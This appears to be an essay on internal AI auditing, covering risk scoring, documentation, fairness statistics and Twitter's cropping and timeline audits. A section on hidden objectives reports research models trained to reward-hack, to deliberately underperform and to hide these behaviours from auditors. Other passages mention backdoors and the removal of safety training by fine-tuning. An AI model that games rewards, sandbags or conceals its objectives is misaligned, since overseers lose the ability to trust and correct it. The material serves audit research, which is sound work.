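Based on the first two scores, the auditors would investigate the theft of photographs before the smile problem. If the company then installs an alarm that reports any theft immediately, the product of the theft's scores falls from 168 to 48, and the theft ranks below the smile problem. But a thief is still as likely to get the photographs and could do as much harm with them.

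Shebl and colleagues explain why such rankings mislead. The scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores gives a number with no clear meaning. A product of 60 can come from 24 different combinations, including a severity of 10 with a difficulty of detection of 1, and a severity of 1 with a difficulty of detection of 10. Small disagreements also have uneven effects. Scoring the likelihood of theft as 4 instead of 3 raises the product by 56 points, whereas one extra point for the likelihood of the smile problem adds only 10.

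The method especially underrates rare catastrophes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies it to deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to mislead its human reviewers and later takes harmful actions. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic, the likelihood as low and the chance of detection as extremely small, and concludes that the failure deserves the highest priority. But if "low" means a likelihood of 1, the product is only 100 out of a possible 1,000, well below the score for the stolen photographs. A sensible precaution is to examine every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product.

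The list may also be incomplete. Shebl and colleagues studied two hospital teams in England that used the method to analyse how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics. The researchers then checked the teams' lists against 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The numbers are small and hospital staff don't report every incident, but the teams were experienced and were analysing their own work. AI auditors should therefore compare the list with complaints and incident records. They should be suspicious if every entry came from one meeting with the engineers, or if no score changed after testing.

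### Artifact collection

In the third stage, the auditors gather the documents that the product team should have produced during development. They work from a checklist, which they also use to see whether the team followed the company's procedures. The main items are a model card, which lists the model's uses and test results, and a datasheet, which describes a dataset's origin and contents.

These documents help the auditors decide what to test. Company X trained its smile detector on CelebA, a public collection of photographs of celebrities. The datasheet shows a fairly even balance of women and men, but 77.8 per cent of the people are 45 or younger, so the auditors would want to test the detector on older customers. The model card also includes a warning that someone might treat a smile as proof of happiness and use the detector for purposes it doesn't suit.

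Often the documents don't exist. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that clients could not locate their data or the people who had decided on trade-offs. Raji and colleagues allow auditors to write the missing documents afterwards or to make the product team write them. This may be unavoidable, but a document written two years late records what people remember, or what they wish they had done. If the auditors write it, they are also relying on their own work as evidence. The file dates usually show that the documents were written late, because they all fall shortly before the audit.

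A checklist can hide the same problem if it records only whether a document exists or a check took place. Raji and colleagues therefore advise against yes-or-no questions. They suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk, which is harder to do if they never assessed it.

### Testing

The auditors now try to make the system fail, starting with the failures the FMEA ranks highest. For the smile detector, they could use pairs of photographs that differ in only one respect, such as the person's apparent age. For the child-abuse tool, they would enter a range of family profiles and check whether details associated with race or poverty changed the score. An auditor who can also inspect the training data and weights may be able to find out why a failure occurs. The auditors record the results in an ethical risk analysis chart, rating each risk high, medium or low by its likelihood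 and severity.

Such tests can only find problems that someone thought to look for. A research manager interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* had about a month to build each set of adversarial test data, and did it by thinking of words that might cause trouble. A test set made this way is limited to what a few people can think of in a short time. The auditors can show how much it covers by listing the failures in the FMEA that they did not test.

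### How many cases a comparison needs

A comparison between groups requires enough cases to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose the hiring program wrongly rejects 5 per cent of qualified men and 8 per cent of qualified women, and the auditors have to discover this from a sample. They choose a significance level of 5 per cent, so if the true rates were equal, they would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. They also choose a power of 80 per cent, so they would detect the real difference four times in five.

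Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,060

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. The middle bracket measures how much the two error rates would vary from sample to sample, and the last is the gap the auditors want to detect. With 1,060 qualified people in each group, they would expect to find about 53 wrongly rejected men and 85 wrongly rejected women. With 300 in each group, they would expect 15 and 24, and would detect the gap only about one time in three.

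Only qualified applicants count towards the 1,060, so if three in ten are qualified, the auditors need about 3,500 applicants from each group. They also have to know who was qualified, which probably means paying recruiters to read thousands of old applications. If the audit criterion allows a gap of one percentage point, they must show a gap larger than that, which raises the number of qualified applicants needed to about 2,380 per group.

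Auditors often have far less data than this. *KAISEN* (2026) describes a benchmark for fairness tests of medical risk models in which the typical subgroup has 308 patients and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, has 30. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how small a group can be before a test becomes useless. If a program rejects 90 per cent of all applicants, even the rejection of every member of a group is statistically significant only if the group has at least 35 members.

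When groups are small, a single decision can determine whether a program passes a fixed limit such as the four-fifths rule. If three of ten men and two of ten women get an interview, the ratio is 0.67, below the limit of 0.8, and the program fails. One more interview for a woman would bring the ratio to 1. Ferrara and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors report the range of gaps consistent with the data, and they provide one method for large groups and another for small ones.

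The usual test also favours the company, because it assumes that any gap is within the limit unless the data show otherwise. A company that collects very little data will therefore nearly always pass. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors who want to conclude that a system is fair might reverse the assumption. They would presume that the gap is too large, and the company would need enough data to show that it isn't. A finding of "no significant difference" deserves little confidence if the audit report doesn't give the size of each group.

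### Reflection

In the final stage, the auditors compare the results with the expectations they set out in scoping and update the risk analysis. They and the engineers then write a plan for fixing the problems. For the photo booth, Company X could retrain the detector on a wider range of faces, switch the automatic camera off by default, ask customers for permission before using it, and explain how the company stores their pictures. Raji and colleagues think the company could go ahead with the booth after making these changes. The child-abuse tool is a harder case, and they accept that the company might have to delay or cancel it.

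The auditors collect the documents from every stage in a design history file, an idea that Raji and colleagues borrowed from makers of medical devices. The file should let someone who was not involved reconstruct the main decisions. The auditors then summarise the file in a report for the company's leaders.

A useful finding is specific enough for someone to act on. In one sample finding from Gomez and colleagues, a developer had deleted parts of its incident logs under its normal retention rules before investigators could use them. The auditors rate the problem as medium, explain that it makes repeat incidents more likely, and recommend keeping records of suspicious sessions longer, for example for 90 days. The entry also gives the managers' response, a deadline and the team responsible. Reflection has usually failed if the report recommends "further work on fairness" without naming a person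 or a date.

### What auditors do in practice

Schiff and colleagues found that AI auditors had largely adopted the planning, performing and reporting stages of a financial audit. The five-stage framework fits within these, with scoping and mapping under planning, artifact collection and testing under performing, and reflection under reporting. Auditors followed the financial model less closely in the details, changing their methods and documents from one client to the next. An audit could take from a few weeks to more than a year. Auditors put more effort into identifying risks than into measuring or reducing them.

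Several also built models for their clients, to improve performance or reduce bias, so they would be judging their own work in any later audit.

Many of the auditors had no specific measure of success, and some were surprised by the question. Others pointed to a finished report, a smaller gap between groups or a change in how the client worked. One said that success begins when the client carries out the recommendations. A finished report is the easiest of these to count but the weakest evidence that the system has improved. The company could learn more by repeating the original test on the corrected system, with as many cases as before.

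Almost every audit ended in a technical report, nearly always for readers inside the company. Some auditors suspected that clients might adapt a report for a regulator, and one suggested editing the internal version for a website. Schiff and colleagues found that publication remained mostly hypothetical, and the auditors did not control it.

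## What full access lets an auditor find

An outsider auditing the hiring program can send it invented CVs and count how many lead to an interview. The company's own auditors can also read the old applications the program learned from and its decision records, and ask the engineers why they built it as they did. The table lists six things insiders can do, with a hypothetical finding for each and the nearest substitute available to outsiders.

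| What an insider can do | What it might reveal about the hiring program | An outsider's nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the training data | The program learned from recruiters who seldom interviewed women for engineering jobs | Guess at the data from the program's decisions |
| Run an experiment on live users | Recruiters interview more women when they see applications in random order | Send in matched pairs of invented applicants |
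| Read the logs | The interview rate for women fell after an update in March | Collect accounts from rejected applicants |
| Inspect the model's internals | The program still infers an applicant's sex after the company has removed the names | Change one detail of a CV at a time and compare the results |
| Test before release | The program rejects people returning from a career break | Wait until real applicants have lost interviews |
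| Interview the builders | Nobody has checked the cut-off score since the first version | Read whatever the company has published |

Auditors can sometimes find problems without full access. Gender Shades exposed large accuracy gaps in commercial face-classification programs using only their outputs. But an outsider who finds a gap this way usually can't tell what caused it, and finds it only after the product is on sale.

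### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for deeper access. It is about third-party auditors, who at the time had little more than black-box access to the leading models, but its argument also explains what a company's own auditors gain. The paper divides full access into white-box and "outside-the-box" access. With white-box access, auditors can inspect the model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input) and train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the model, such as its training data, source code, documentation and the results of the company's earlier tests.

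A black-box auditor, who sees only a system's inputs and outputs, has to guess which inputs matter because there are far too many to try them all. Testing a hiring system with a few thousand CVs will probably miss a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A system can also pass a statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is still biased. If the developer knows the test in advance, it can correct the answers to the test cases without fixing the fault. A black-box auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined it or a separate filter blocked it. If someone stole the model, only the model's own refusal would protect the public.

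White-box access gives the auditor better ways to make a system fail. For example, the auditor can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of an input would alter the output. The auditor can then use the gradient to work step by step towards an input that causes a failure, instead of trying changes at random. This works most directly on images, because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, but researchers have also adapted it to text.

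Another method is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further. Safety training often stops a model from giving out dangerous information without removing that information from the model. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can do the same will learn what the model could do for someone who stole it. Without fine-tuning, the auditor may see only refusals and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't contain the information.

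Auditors can also look for information inside the model. Suppose they want to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit the user's politics. They could compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, but matching answers would not rule out a difference on some other question. With white-box access, they could train a second program to predict the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If it can't, Casper and colleagues argue, this is stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt to the user's politics. Successful predictions would be harder to interpret, because the activations can contain information about a user's politics that doesn't affect the answers.

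Information beyond the model itself, such as how its training data was made, helps auditors decide where to look. If the people who wrote a model's training examples all came from one country, auditors can test for that country's assumptions. Auditors who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that it has real advantages. The auditor observes what the system does, can use the same method on any design, and is less likely to leak secrets. The paper overstates the case when it calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, since a model may act differently when it detects a test. Still, Casper and colleagues agree that some of the best attacks on language models, including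 prompts written by hand, need no inside access. They also describe successful attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 that researchers first developed on openly available models.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Internals and documents can suggest where and why a system might fail, but the auditor still has to run it to find out whether it does. The practical dispute is over who gets the extra access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways, such as input and output testing, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and Google had an obvious interest in making it.

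### Twitter's image-cropping audit

In 2018, Twitter began using a program to crop photographs in its timeline. The program scored each part of a picture for saliency, an estimate of how likely people were to look there, and centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. Before release, staff tested it by placing two faces from different groups in one image and recording which face contained that point. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) reports that they ran 200 trials for each pair of groups and found no racial or gender bias. In September 2020, users began posting pictures in which the crop kept a white face and cut out a Black one.

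The company then carried out a larger audit, which Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra describe in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). Two of them worked on Twitter's machine-learning ethics team and the third on a team that improved the company's models, so the auditors were not fully separate from the builders. They took photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records people's gender and ethnic group. They paired photographs at random from two groups, ran the program on the combined image and noted which person it favoured. They did this 10,000 times for each of six pairs of groups. An unbiased program would favour each group half the time.

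Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports the main results as differences from that 50 per cent. The program favoured women over men by 8 percentage points and white people over Black people by 4. It favoured white women over Black women by 7 points, and white men over Black men by 2. In the most unequal comparison, Yee and colleagues found that the program favoured white women over Black men 63.5 per cent of the time. The results confirmed what users had said about race but contradicted those who thought the program favoured men.

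The earlier test was probably too small. If the true rate was 54 per cent, 200 trials would have produced a statistically significant result only about one time in five. The later audit was much more sensitive, though less precise than it looks. Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point, but their smallest group contained only 213 photographs. Drawing from the same photographs thousands of times gives a precise estimate for those photographs, but a less precise one for other people's.

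The auditors could also see the saliency scores, while users saw only the finished crops. When the auditors scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the program's preference for white men over Black men reversed, so the rest of the picture evidently affected the result. The auditors suspected that the program favoured high contrast, since most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, but said they had not proved it.

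They found a second problem in the rule for choosing the crop. Two faces in a group photograph might have almost identical scores, but the program always chose the face with the higher score. If many people posted that photograph, every copy would show the same person and cut out the other, so a tiny difference in score could have a large effect on who appeared on the site.

Yee and colleagues recommended that Twitter stop using saliency to crop photographs. They thought equal cropping rates across groups would leave the main problem unsolved, because the program would still control how people appeared and could not take a picture's meaning into account. Cropping out the darker-skinned of two people means something different in a picture of software engineers than in a picture of criminals. In May 2021, Twitter began showing photographs of standard proportions in full on its mobile apps.

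The audit probably strengthened the case for a change that Twitter had already begun. Users had complained first, and in October 2020, while its analysis was still under way, the company promised to rely less on automated cropping. It started testing the new display in March 2021, two months before it published the audit's results.

### Twitter's experiment on political content

Twitter's other well-known internal study depended on an experiment that no outsider could have run. In 2016, the company stopped showing every tweet in chronological order and began ranking the home timeline by what it predicted each user would want to see. It withheld the new timeline from a random 1 per cent of accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared these accounts four years later with a random 4 per cent that had the ranked timeline. The 1 per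 cent group alone included nearly two million accounts in daily use.

They measured how much the ranking increased a party's audience. Suppose 10 per cent of people with the old timeline and 15 per cent of people with the ranked one see at least one tweet from a party on a given day. The second audience is one and a half times the first, so the party's amplification is 50 per cent. If the two audiences were the same size, it would be zero.

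The study covered 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, from April to August 2020. In six of the countries, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. In Germany, there was no statistically significant difference. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

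But when Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually, they found no link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because a party's audience includes each person only once. Suppose two parties have ten politicians each, and every politician reaches 100 different people. The ranking then doubles every politician's audience. If the politicians in one party all gain the same 100 readers, the party's audience grows from 1,000 to 1,100. If those in the other party each gain a different 100, its audience grows from 1,000 to 2,000. A company that wanted to look neutral could truthfully have published only the result for individuals.

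Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of people who had chosen different settings. But people with the old timeline saw tweets that others had shared because of the ranking, so the two groups influenced each other. Huszár and colleagues think this made the differences look smaller than they were. Twitter had also used earlier comparisons between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking under study kept changing. The experiment also could not explain why the right gained more. One possible reason is that the parties used Twitter differently.

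An outsider could have set up fake accounts or recruited volunteers, but could not have switched off the ranking for a random sample of real users for four years. Twitter seems to have created the comparison to judge the quality of its timeline, and the political study used it later. Internal auditors therefore have reason to ask product teams to keep a small group of users off each new ranking system from launch, because nobody can create an unaffected group afterwards.

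### Searching for hidden objectives

Safety teams worry about models that secretly pursue an aim their developers did not intend. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Samuel Marks set up a game to test whether auditors could detect such a model. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scores its answers, which is called reward hacking, and then trained it to hide this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

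The game showed that people can uncover a hidden objective, at least in one model. It gives very little evidence about how often they would succeed or what access they need. With three successes in four attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. Even a perfect match between access and success would be weak evidence that access made the difference. If three teams had deep access and one did not, a single failure would fall on the team without it one time in four by chance.

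Another game from 2025 gives some support to the argument for deeper access. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough in that game to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, replaced the people with an AI agent. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The agent questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

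| What the agent could use | Share of runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied answers with the opening words already written | 51.6% |
| Changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

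The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on those with the strongest training against confession. Trying to make models more honest hurt the audits because the models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

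Some white-box tools produced useful clues that the agent failed to use. For example, one model had learned to write code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. A tool that labels patterns in the model's activations picked out the format of programming competitions, which was close to the answer. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such clues.

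These results do not show that outsiders can do as well as insiders. The three best tools need more access than an ordinary chat window offers, and a company would have to grant it. The agent also had none of the outside-the-box information that a company's auditors might have. The training data for these models openly described or demonstrated the hidden behaviours, so an auditor who could search it would probably have found most of them quickly. In a commercial model's enormous training data, the relevant examples might be a tiny part of the total, or there might be none.

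The test models can also distort the comparison between tools. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule, such as one about whether to buy a car. That training had damaged the models' ability to hold a normal conversation. Wang and colleagues trained new versions by a gentler method and tried nine auditing tools on both sets. One white-box tool, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into words, tended to improve most on the new versions that had recovered the most general ability.

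This is a correlation, and it was clear for only one of the nine tools. But it means a white-box method may fail in an experiment partly because the researchers damaged the model. Sheshadri and colleagues point to the opposite risk, that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. A company has no good reason yet to abandon either kind of tool. It would learn more by planting faults in copies of its own models and checking which its auditors find.

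### Missing demographic data

Internal auditors may be able to read every record the company holds and still not know the sex or race of the people in them. Suppose the hiring program also handled 500 applicants who did not give their sex, and picked 150 of them for interview. Among those who gave it, the rates are still 30 per cent for men and 21 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.7. If the 150 were all men and the other 350 all women, the ratio would fall to 0.4. If the 150 were all women and the 350 all men, women would have the higher rate. Neither extreme is likely, but an audit report that gives only the ratio of 0.7 leaves out this uncertainty.

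*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that a report should include to help readers interpret its rates. None requires the institution to collect more demographic data. One is to recalculate a rate with different random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers in a computation, so that readers don't mistake chance variation for an effect of the missing data. New York City's law on hiring tools already requires companies to publish the number of people whose category is unknown. The city's rules also let companies leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and these may be the people about whom least is known.

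Auditors can look for the missing details elsewhere, as Yee and colleagues did at Twitter, but this brings other problems. They converted the ethnic groups in Wikidata into the broad racial categories of the US census, dropped every subgroup with fewer than 100 photographs, and studied only men and women. Their main results therefore cover Black and white celebrities but leave out Asian people.

Privacy rules can weaken the data further. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two programs, one that predicts reoffending and one that predicts healthcare coverage. They found that removing or disguising personal details could make measured gaps between groups unreliable, though measuring these gaps is among the simplest tasks in auditing. The paper is about outside auditors, but an internal team would have the same problem if the company's privacy staff gave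 it the same reduced data. Before accepting that data, the team could ask those staff to measure the gaps in both the original and reduced data and report how far the results differ.

### Systems that belong to other teams

"Full access" usually means full access to one system. Twitter's political study examined the home timeline, but people whose timelines were not ranked still received automated recommendations in search results, notifications and suggestions of whom to follow. Separate programs selected the advertisements. The study therefore could not show how the whole site affected a party's audience.

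The same could happen with the hiring program. Its auditors might inspect every line of its code and find that it treats men and women equally, while another team's advertising system shows the vacancies mostly to men. Few women would apply, and the auditors couldn't learn why from the hiring program's records. They can guard against this by following a few people from the first advertisement to the final decision and noting each point where they need another team's permission to continue. They can then list those points in their report so that readers know where the audit stopped.

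### Four kinds of information

The access auditors need can vary even within one system. Gomez and colleagues sort the information internal auditors might request into four kinds.

| Information | Examples | What auditors can't judge without it | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | Who is responsible for decisions | Low |
| Procedural | Operating procedures, system documentation, test methods | Whether the company has designed its controls well | Moderate |
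| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, observation of daily work | Whether the controls work in practice | Medium to high |
| Technical | Weights, logs, detailed test results, infrastructure settings | What the model can do and whether automated controls work | Highest |

The security argument for restricting access goes beyond the theft of a model's weights. A document that explains how a filter works can help someone evade it, and an incident record may reveal an unrepaired weakness. Each additional person with access is also someone an attacker could trick or bribe.

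Restrictions can also make auditors miss problems, a drawback that a company may prefer to overlook. Boeing had written procedures for making its 737 MAX aircraft, but Gomez and colleagues note that audits of the daily work found staff systematically failing to follow them. Auditors who had read only the procedures would have missed this. Giving auditors access may also add little risk of leaks, because many engineers already have the same information. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than outside auditors to pass know-how to competitors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

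A company can avoid much of the conflict between security and access by matching auditors' access to the question. Auditors need minutes, messages and interviews, but not the model's weights, to find out whether managers followed the rules at a release gate. When they are checking a model for a dangerous capability, they need to run it and perhaps fine-tune it, which they can do in a secure room. Security is a weaker reason to refuse them interviews or incident records than to refuse them the weights, because they are employees who already work under the company's confidentiality rules. A company that gives its auditors the weights but doesn't let them speak to the engineers is probably protecting something other than its model.

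### Blind spots shared with the builders

Auditors who work beside the builders may have the same ideas as the builders about what could go wrong. Some Twitter users had complained that the company's image-cropping program focused on women's bodies instead of their faces. Twitter's auditors checked 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, and found that the program cropped away from the head in at most three of each hundred. In those cases, it had usually picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. The auditors concluded that they had no evidence of the problem.

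In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane began with photographs that users had posted. Many showed women at red-carpet events, standing in front of walls covered with company logos. They collected 336 such photographs and ran Twitter's cropping program on them. In 138, or 41 per cent, the crop focused on the woman's body. The share ranged from 19 to 79 per cent across the albums. Google's and Apple's cropping programs nearly always kept the face.

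Both studies trace the problem to the program's tendency to crop towards lettering. Their results differ because the insiders used a general set of celebrity photographs, while Prabhu and colleagues looked for the conditions in which the program failed, so their 41 per cent is not an estimate for all photographs on Twitter. The insiders had seen that a shirt number could move the crop but did not test pictures full of lettering. The outsiders, using code that Twitter had published, found the larger problem by starting from the complaints.

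Reading the builders' own test results can similarly narrow an auditor's search. In one part of their experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of earlier automated tests. Agents with summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to check ideas from the summaries. They found models that deferred to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without summaries, but they found a bias about animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

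People may not behave like AI agents. Casper and colleagues are also right to value earlier results, which show auditors what nobody has tested. Auditors can use those results and still think independently if they write their own list of possible failures before opening the builders' files.

### Harms that only users see

Some failures appear only when people use a system in ways its builders did not expect. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that never comes up in controlled tests. Before release, an auditor has no logs of real use to examine. After release, the logs record what the system did, but often not what it meant to the person concerned.

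The hiring program's logs, for example, would contain every application it rejected, but nothing about a blind person whose screen reader could not open the form, or a woman who heard that the program was unfair and never applied. The company's auditors could find these people only by reading complaints or by asking people outside the company.

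## Why the output is so often a document

Internal auditors usually report what they learn about a system in a document. Companies publish few of these documents, but outsiders learn little about the work from anything else. A good document, which records a real test and the decision that followed it, can look much like a poor one.

### Four kinds of document

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that describes a trained model's intended uses, training and test data, results and limits. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups, and for combinations such as older women, because a good average can hide bad results for a small group.

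Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed an equivalent for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which they first circulated in 2018. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet describing how they perform. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, whom it covers, how they collected and cleaned the data, which uses it suits and who maintains it.

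An impact assessment is usually a form that the product team fills in before release. In Microsoft's template, the team lists each intended use, the people it affects, how it could harm them and what the team will do about it.

A system card covers the whole product, including the filters and human checks around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares system cards across the industry and describes their usual contents as intended uses, details of the model and its data, test results, and known limitations. The last column of this table shows what each document might include for the hiring program.

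| Document | Subject | Possible entry for the hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | The applications date from 2015 to 2022, and four in five came from men |
| Model card | A model | The model picked 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women |
| Impact assessment | A planned use | People returning from a career break could lose interviews, so a recruiter will read their applications |
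| System card | The product as people use it | Recruiters can overrule the program, and did so in 4 per cent of cases |

The names of these documents don't reliably indicate their contents. Sidhpurwala and colleagues count 22 system cards from Meta, which explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram decide what to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic use "system card" for long technical reports on safety tests. Microsoft publishes similar information in "Transparency Notes", and Google mostly in model cards. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI also calls the document a model card.

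### Who fills them in and who approves them

Under the 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the product team completes an impact assessment form early in a project and must get the required approvals before development starts. The team then updates the form at least once a year and before each new stage of release, and gets new approvals each time.

The arrangements for model cards are often less clear. Deng and colleagues found that some companies still had not decided who was responsible for documentation, and that standards differed between teams. A public card also needs contributions from people with different aims. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes engineers focusing on performance, safety staff on risk and communications staff on the company's public message. If the three groups work separately, the card may combine a test result from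 one with a reassuring sentence from another.

Frontier developers may also write internal reports for the people who approve a release. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then made a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decided. The public system card is a separate document. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, notes that the evidence most critical to a decision may never leave the company.

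Approving a document is also different from approving the system it describes. A lawyer might confirm that a card describes the hiring program accurately without considering whether a ratio of 0.7 is acceptable. An auditor who finds a signature on a card should ask what the signer was approving.

### Why audits end in documents

A document is the easiest way to show that a stage of an audit is finished. A manager can confirm that scoping is complete by asking for the ethical review, but would need much longer to find out whether the auditors understood who the system might harm. Procedures therefore tend to define each stage by its paperwork, and people working to a deadline tend to produce the paperwork first.

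Writing a document also takes less work than most of the changes an audit might recommend. Retraining the hiring program on better data could take months, while adding a warning to its model card takes an afternoon. Once the company has a template, it can reuse it for every product. Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation is expensive because it needs staff to run the safety tests, trace the data and keep track of versions. But a company can save most of that money by writing a less thorough document, and many readers won't notice what is missing.

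Releasing a document is also relatively safe for the company. Letting outsiders examine a model could expose trade secrets or unknown faults, whereas the company can read every sentence of a card before publishing it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies tend to publish many test results but often give too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests.

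Regulators also demand documents. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, for example, lists the technical documentation that developers of high-risk systems must keep. An inspector can check a file against such a list even without the skill or access to test the model.

Finally, documents have become part of some people's jobs. Deng and colleagues found that, in studies from 2018 to 2022, companies often lacked documentation because few saw its importance or rewarded anyone for writing it. More recent studies describe it as routine. In a few companies, good documentation of continuing model tests now counts towards staff performance targets. The review treats this as progress, since people keep up tedious work more reliably when their employer rewards it. But a careless target will reward people for writing cards that nobody reads, because it is much easier to count finished documents than to judge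 whether they influenced anyone.

Across the studies in the review, practitioners describe documentation shrinking to a compliance task, and they mostly blame a lack of time and staff. A team with one week before a launch has time to fill in a form, but not to run the month of tests needed to fill it in accurately. Some practitioners also struggle to keep documents current while the models change.

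### What documentation is good for

Even so, companies without documentation have worse problems. Deng and colleagues cite a field study by Passi and Jackson of a team that had not properly recorded how it prepared its data or why it chose its measures of success. The team's coworkers then had trouble interpreting the test results and explaining the model's outputs. At the hiring company, an engineer might set the program's cut-off score and leave a year later. Without a record of her reason, her successor would have to guess whether she chose the score carefully or used a default.

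Some companies also keep databases of failures that users have reported, which let one team learn from another's mistakes.

Writing a document can itself improve a system, because some questions are hard to answer without thinking. For this reason, Gebru and colleagues did not want companies to automate datasheets. An engineer who has to explain who is missing from a dataset may notice the gap for the first time. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners said one of Google's guidebooks for designers helped them see risks to customers they had overlooked. This evidence comes from the practitioners' own accounts, and people may overrate a tool they have chosen to use.

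A published document also gives outsiders a claim to check, if the company commits itself to something specific. Because Twitter disclosed the number of trials in its first test of the image-cropping program, outsiders could work out that the test was probably too small. If Twitter had written only that it had "tested extensively for bias", nobody outside could have identified the weakness.

### Ritual and symbolic compliance

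Two scholars of older kinds of oversight explain how organisations can produce plenty of evidence of control without much control. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting professor Michael Power asked why auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. He saw that people rarely know whether an audit has worked. If no scandal follows a clean report, the auditors may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to find.

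Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself, because these systems leave records that auditors can compare with a standard. Organisations respond by arranging their work to produce the right records. The audit then becomes what Power called a ritual of verification, which reassures people whether or not they learn anything from it.

He described two ways this goes wrong. In the first, decoupling, a few specialists keep the auditors satisfied while everyone else works as before. At the hiring company, a compliance officer might write every model card without ever speaking to an engineer. In the second, colonisation, people change their real work to suit the audit. The engineers might stop looking for problems that the template doesn't mention, such as the form that blind applicants can't open.

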